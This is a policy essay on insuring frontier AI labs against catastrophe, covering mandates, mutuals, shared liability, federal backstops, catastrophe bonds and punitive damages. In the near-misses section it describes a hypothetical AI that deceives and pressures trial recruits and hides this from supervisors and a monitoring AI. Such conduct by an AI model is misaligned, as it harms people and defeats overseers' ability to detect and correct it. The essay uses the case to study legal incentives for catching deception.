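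The mandate Trout prefers would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. Each lab would have to carry at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating, and couldn't meet the requirement with a captive insurer that it owns. The rating matters because a weak insurer could undercut its rivals by holding too little money to pay a large claim.

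Nobody sells this cover. Insurers might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, but it would cost 6% to 10% of the limit a year, at least 12 times the rate for ordinary cyber insurance, which is usually 0.5% or less. Trout expects insurers not to sell cover much above $500 million. A law that required $2 billion of cover from this market would unintentionally shut down every frontier lab.

Weil is less worried about labs that can't afford their premiums, because he thinks the system is working if the price of insuring a dangerous practice forces a lab to slow down. That is right when an insurer has examined a lab and found it dangerous. But if insurers refuse to cover any lab because they dislike unfamiliar risks, their refusal doesn't show which labs are safe.

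A mandate also depends on liability law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a report to California's government, points out that insurance stops tracking risk if labs aren't liable for the harm they do. Without that liability, an insurer could collect premiums on a $2 billion policy every year and never send an inspector, because it would never expect to pay a claim.

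Trout therefore wants to change liability at the same time. Developers would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would not have to prove negligence, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. In return, the law would cap what a developer owes. Trout thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make labs do less without making them more careful.

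Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks limited liability makes no sense for frontier AI, though he takes no position on whether it suits nuclear power. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI model safe, so he wants labs or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. A liability cap of $200 billion would change little for a lab with $130 billion, which could not pay more than it has anyway. The cap would matter much more if the other labs had to cover the damages that lab could not pay.

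Strict liability may also leave the people it is supposed to protect worse off. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that this could happen if the cost of insuring them against injury rises by more than the added safety is worth. For example, a customer might pay for a developer's liability cover through higher prices when her own health insurance would have covered the same injury for less. This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday harm to users, but it is weaker when the harm comes from a biological attack, because most victims would never have bought anything from the lab.

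Insurers might also lobby against any further expansion of liability, since they would be paying for it. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby too, and that a study of the major American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. He adds that courts tend to award more when they know the defendant is insured.

### A mutual or a forced pool?

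Someone still has to supply the $2 billion. Trout suggests the government invite the labs to form a mutual and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they don't. Nuclear power has both kinds of insurer.

A mutual should be cheaper for the labs because it returns its surplus to its members. The labs could also lend it engineers, as nuclear operators lend theirs to inspect one another's plants. In a joint underwriting association, the government would more or less force commercial insurers to cover the labs together. Trout expects this to lead to higher premiums, a more hostile relationship between insurers and labs, and less work on prevention than under a mutual. Either kind of insurer would probably have no competitor, so a lab could not shop around for an easier inspection. A joint underwriting association could also use its lack of competition to overcharge, so Trout suggests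 regulating its premiums.

A mutual would need capital at the start and a right to demand more from its members after a loss. If five labs each paid in $200 million a year, the mutual would take two years without a claim to collect $2 billion, and a $2 billion claim would then empty it. If the labs shared a loss of that size equally, each would pay $400 million, whichever of them had caused it. The other four labs would bear 80% of the cost, which gives them a strong reason to care how the fifth behaves.

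Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not if they organize a boycott, so a mutual couldn't shut out an AI company arbitrarily. This is a problem because refusing cover is the most powerful thing an insurer can do. Under a mandate, a lab without cover would have to stop work, and the owners of the mutual that refused it would be its competitors. Even if the refusal were justified, the lab would have good reason to sue. A right of appeal to a regulator would help, as would a joint underwriting association that could cover the rejected lab at a higher price.

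The Act also protects the business of insurance, but an agreement among labs to delay their next models may not count as insurance business. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests that Congress write an explicit exemption to remove the doubt.

A mutual owned by rival labs would also have to protect their trade secrets. Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms belong to mutuals, although they compete for clients and could buy commercial insurance. But a law firm's claims mostly reveal its past mistakes, while an inspector at a frontier lab might learn how its next model works. A mutual could employ its own inspectors and keep their reports from directors appointed by rival labs. It would have to be careful about borrowing the labs' engineers,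 who would later return to their own companies.

The hardest problem for a mutual is that all its members would want low premiums. Trout says a mutual can be a real check on labs because no single policyholder controls its board, but that doesn't stop several labs from jointly pressing for weaker inspections. Each lab's fear of paying for its rivals' disasters should lead it to favor strict inspection. But the premium is due this year and the disaster may never happen, and there would be much less need to mandate insurance if labs weighed the two properly.

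The nuclear mutual has many more members than a mutual of five labs would have, and it has a government regulator behind it. The labs' mutual would need substitutes, such as independent directors, a legal minimum for its capital, and outside reinsurers who could refuse to renew its cover if its inspections became too lenient.

### When one lab can't pay

Friedman's main proposal, "shared residual liability", would require the other frontier labs to cover any losses that the lab responsible could not pay for itself. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer. This would give labs a reason to watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools that make models safer.

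Each lab's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI, much as the federal agency that insures bank deposits uses a formula to set what each bank pays. These numbers are easy to check, but they measure the scale of a lab's work, not how careful it is. Two labs of the same size would pay the same amount even if one spent $500 million a year more on safety. The formula therefore needs a term for inspection results, so its accuracy would again depend on whether inspectors can judge a lab.

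Sharing the loss could also make the responsible lab less careful. Friedman's simplest answer is that the other labs pay nothing until the responsible lab has exhausted its own money, which works like a deductible. But he thinks bankruptcy might destroy useful safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy the lab's staff and models. The law could instead set a fixed threshold and treat the other labs' payments as a loan.

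He also argues that labs will watch their rivals more closely if they expect them to become more reckless. This is plausible only if labs can see what their rivals are doing and have some way to stop it. Shared liability therefore makes more sense when combined with a compulsory mutual, because the labs could then send inspectors and refuse cover.

### Federal reinsurance

Several proposals would have the government cover losses larger than the industry can pay. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, draft of April 2025) suggests three tiers: compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool for "recurring, non-catastrophic losses", and federal reinsurance for extreme losses.

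Pooling recurring losses seems a mistake. A lab can afford these losses, insurers can learn to price them, and they are the lab's most regular reminder to be careful. If the industry shares them, each lab pays for only part of the losses its own carelessness causes. A pool would do more good covering losses too large for a single lab to pay.

CSIS proposes that private insurance cover roughly the first $500 million of losses and an industry-funded pool cover losses up to the low tens of billions, with a federal backstop above both. It prefers this arrangement, which is modeled on nuclear insurance, to that of the federal terrorism insurance program. Under the terrorism program, the government pays most of an insurer's losses above a deductible, and Trout and colleagues report evidence that this has made people less careful.

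CSIS also wants Congress to prepare the backstop but bring it in only after the government has collected data on AI incidents and worked out which losses businesses can't insure. The law would have to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be, and who decides. Otherwise the courts may spend years settling these questions. Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and they did not settle until January 2024.

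The backstop can be expensive even in years when it pays nothing, although CSIS says it would never pay out and would cost nothing if AI turns out to be easily insurable. If there is a 0.5% chance each year that the government will have to pay $50 billion, the backstop costs taxpayers an average of $250 million a year. Labs that get it free receive a subsidy of that size, which grows as their models become more dangerous.

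Trout and colleagues suggest that the government instead ask for premiums, security measures and more openness in return for the promise. They point out that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce.

Stetler cites federal flood insurance as one of his precedents, but that program charged many homeowners less than their risk justified, and in 2017 Congress had to cancel $16 billion of its debt. Politicians find it hard to raise premiums on coastal homeowners, and they might have the same trouble with AI companies that drive the stock market.

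Taxpayers would still be exposed without a backstop, because after a large enough disaster Congress would be under great pressure to help the victims, and perhaps the labs too. Trout and colleagues argue that labs already have this implicit protection, so an explicit scheme would at least let the government set conditions before a disaster.

### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil would raise some of the money from investors instead. A lab would sponsor a catastrophe bond, and investors would buy it by paying into a separate company that holds the money in safe assets. The lab would pay them a yearly return. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, some or all of the investors' money would go towards the damages. Otherwise, they would get it back when the bond ended.

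Reti and Weil guess that investors should expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and that they would want an extra return of four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. The lab's yearly payment, as a share of the money raised, would be:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five labs each paid $10 million a year, they could raise $350–500 million. Reti and Weil think the market might grow to $3–5 billion within years.

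To make labs safer, they propose an independent Catastrophic Risk Index that scores each lab's safety practices. A lab with a better score would pay investors a lower rate. This incentive would be very weak at the market's initial size. A lab's share of the bonds would be at most $100 million, so cutting its rate from 14% to 10% would save it at most $4 million a year, about what Anthropic earned every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. Even in a $5 billion market, the saving would be $40 million a year. The index might matter more if regulators and customers used it too.

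It is also hard to decide when the bonds should pay out. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but could take years. A measurable event, such as a model gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster, but the lab might be the only one able to see it. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguing about whose model was responsible, but a careful lab would pay for a careless one's disaster. Reti and Weil suggest a mixture in which a technical failure freezes the money and a court later decides who gets it.

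Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. A serious AI disaster would probably lower AI share prices too, so investors would lose money on their bonds and their shares at once. Reti and Weil reply that some investors could hedge by betting against technology stocks. They add that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the danger is greater than labs admit. But it might only mean that investors didn't understand the product.

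Trout and colleagues are doubtful about catastrophe bonds because someone still has to inspect the labs and estimate the risk before investors can price a bond. The bonds are also expensive because investors put up all the money in advance, and they supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### Who pays for a $30 billion disaster?

Suppose a scheme combined most of these ideas. Each of five labs must carry $2 billion of cover from a mutual, with a deductible of $100 million. The mutual has sold $500 million of catastrophe bonds. If a lab's cover runs out, the lab pays from its own money until it is bankrupt. The other four then pay up to $3 billion each, and the government covers the rest.

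One of the labs, a small one with $8.1 billion, causes $30 billion of harm, and a court orders it to pay for all of it. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Who pays | Amount | Reason to inspect beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The lab at fault | $0.1 billion deductible, then its remaining $8 billion | Strong, but it is racing its rivals |
| The mutual's own funds | $1.4 billion | Strong, and it can refuse cover |
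| Bond investors | $0.5 billion | Weak, since each holds a small part and relies on the index |
| The other four labs | $12 billion | Strong, but they need the mutual to get inside |
| The government | $8 billion | Strong for the public, weaker for officials who may have left by then |

The mutual pays $1.4 billion of the damages from its own funds, which is less than 5% of the total. Its owners stand to lose another $12 billion, so they should want much stricter inspections than an ordinary insurer would. A joint underwriting association would lack this motive because its owners would be commercial insurers, which have nothing at stake above the $2 billion limit. This is the best reason to prefer a mutual, even though its members want low premiums.

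If the disaster had cost $60 billion, the government would have paid all of the extra $30 billion. The labs, the mutual and the investors would have paid nothing more, so none of them has a financial reason to stop a disaster of that size from getting bigger. Raising the other labs' limit would help, but with a high enough limit, one lab's disaster would bankrupt the entire industry.

The scheme also pays only what a court awards. If victims could prove only $3 billion of the harm, the mutual and its investors would pay $1.9 billion and the lab at fault would pay $1.1 billion. The other labs and the government would pay nothing, and the victims would bear the remaining $27 billion.

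### Punishing near misses

For disasters that nobody could compensate, Weil relies on punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the danger, because there may be no one left to sue after the disaster itself.

He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it lies to some and pressures others, and it hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug badly harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000. Their compensation comes to $10 million. But a system willing to deceive its supervisors might have done far worse, and the jury decides that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

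0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim. A developer that expected to pay these damages would have a reason to check the system for signs of deception before anyone used it.

The $2 billion is enough only if every lab that takes this risk is successfully sued. Suppose only one such system in ten causes an accident that leads to a successful lawsuit. A lab would then pay an average of $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the damages would have to be $20 billion.

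American law doesn't currently allow this. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they rarely allow awards many times larger than compensation. Here the award would be 200 times compensation. State legislatures could drop the need for malice, but they would have less freedom to change the limit on size because it comes partly from the Constitution.

A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make it before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how the system failed and can hear experts from both sides. That is fair, but a regulator can revise the rule the next year if the estimate proves wrong, by which time a mistaken $20 billion verdict might have bankrupted a lab.

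It is unclear how much insurers would help here. Several states, including California, don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a lab there would bear them alone. That gives the lab a strong reason to be careful, but it gives its insurer no reason to send inspectors to look for near misses. If the law allowed this cover, insurers would need far more capital to offer it.

Weil also accepts that his method fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he agrees that labs might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the large ones. He therefore wants the damages for a small accident to depend on how closely it is connected to the large ones. A lab whose model deceived its monitor would owe a lot, because better protection against deception would also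 reduce the chance of catastrophe. A lab whose model made an arithmetic mistake in the same trial might owe nothing extra.

### Collecting incidents and imagining disasters

Insurers would price AI risks better if they knew more about how AI systems fail. CSIS proposes an AI incident database with a voluntary part and a compulsory part. The voluntary part would copy an American aviation scheme that NASA has run since 1976, which receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their near misses in return for some protection from punishment, and NASA removes their names. The compulsory part would cover severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, which companies are least likely to admit.

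Medicine offers an encouraging precedent. Trout and colleagues describe a project that pooled malpractice claims against anesthesiologists from many insurers and used them to develop new safety measures. Deaths and premiums both fell sharply. But anesthesia changes little from year to year, while some lessons about an AI model will be out of date when the next model is released.

CSIS proposes encouraging reporting by protecting reports from use in lawsuits. That could hide evidence from victims, and insurers have little reason to prevent harm that nobody can prove. Congress could reduce this problem by protecting only the report itself, so a victim's lawyer could still demand the lab's original logs.

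CSIS also says that AI incidents need less secrecy than cyberattacks, because criminals can't do much with the knowledge that a chatbot invented a medical code. This is true of everyday mistakes, but a report explaining how somebody got a model to help with a biological weapon would help the next person who wanted to try. The database would therefore need a restricted section for the incidents that matter most.

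Counts of voluntary reports don't give an accident rate. If reports of agents sending money to the wrong person double in a year, the agents may have become worse, or companies may be using twice as many of them. To calculate a rate, insurers also need to know how many payments the agents made.

For disasters that have never happened, Carpenter and colleagues want the government to copy its yearly terrorism exercise, in which insurers estimate what an imaginary attack would cost them. The program costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. More than 700 insurers seem to have taken part in 2017, far more than the 57 firms that joined the private scenario exercises at Lloyd's of London in 2023. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have acted out scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, but such exercises don't usually produce a systematic estimate of the cost.

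The obvious objection is that an AI disaster could spread much further than the damage from a bomb. Carpenter and colleagues answer that many of its effects would be familiar, since a power cut costs about the same whether or not AI caused it. They also think that having to put a number on each loss would discourage wild speculation, though only about the size of a disaster and not its likelihood.

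The government could also find out what insurers already cover. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI risks, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. But each regulator sees only its own state's filings, so nobody has a national record. CSIS suggests compiling one and setting a deadline for insurers to say in every policy whether they cover AI. Some businesses would then learn before a loss that they have no cover. Lloyd's ordered its insurers to make the same disclosure for cyberattacks from 2019.

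### What legislatures have done so far

Legislatures have begun to adopt the information-gathering parts of these plans, but apparently not the financial parts. Illinois requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and several states now have laws on audits or licensed verifiers. None of these laws requires a lab to buy catastrophe insurance, join a mutual or share another lab's losses.

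Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require insurance, but the bill is far from becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, none of which had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks. Clearer liability would make a later insurance mandate more useful, but these are early proposals from the minority party.

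China has gone further with public money. In March 2026 its government issued guidelines calling for a national reserve to support specialized insurance for technology companies, with pilot schemes in three regions. CSIS says the aim is to help businesses adopt new technology faster. A reserve that makes insurance cheaper would speed adoption whether or not anyone inspects the technology.

### Foreign labs and open-weight models

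An American mandate could reach foreign labs by controlling access to American customers. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly every major oil port. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil. Congress could similarly bar American businesses from buying access to a model, and American cloud companies from hosting it, unless its developer had approved insurance.

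This would work on a foreign lab that wanted to sell in the United States, but not on one that sold only at home, even though an accident there could still do harm in America. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, enforce each other's court judgments against AI companies, but he doubts that it is practical.

Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Under Weil's proposal, a lab's decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment by its insurer. The insurer could then test the model without its safeguards, as a criminal would use it, and refuse cover if the model was too dangerous.

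Once a lab releases an open model, neither the lab nor its insurer can take it back. Suppose a lab publishes a model in 2027 and terrorists use a modified copy in 2032. By then the lab may have changed insurers or closed, and the insurer that approved the release may have covered it for only a year. The law could make the lab pay in advance for a longer period of cover, such as ten years. That would better match how long the danger lasts, but the price might stop many labs from releasing any open models, including harmless ones.

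Liability insurance would not cover some of the damage. Weil imagines a case in which Chinese labs learn from an open model released by Meta, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead of them, releases a system that does harm. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, so he thinks the government may have to regulate open releases directly.

A mandate would be hardest to enforce against a foreign lab that releases its model weights for free and has no American customers or property. Congress could forbid American websites to host the weights, but people could download them elsewhere. If someone used the model to do great harm in the United States, no insurer would have inspected the lab or collected premiums from it, and the victims would probably have to turn to the government for help.
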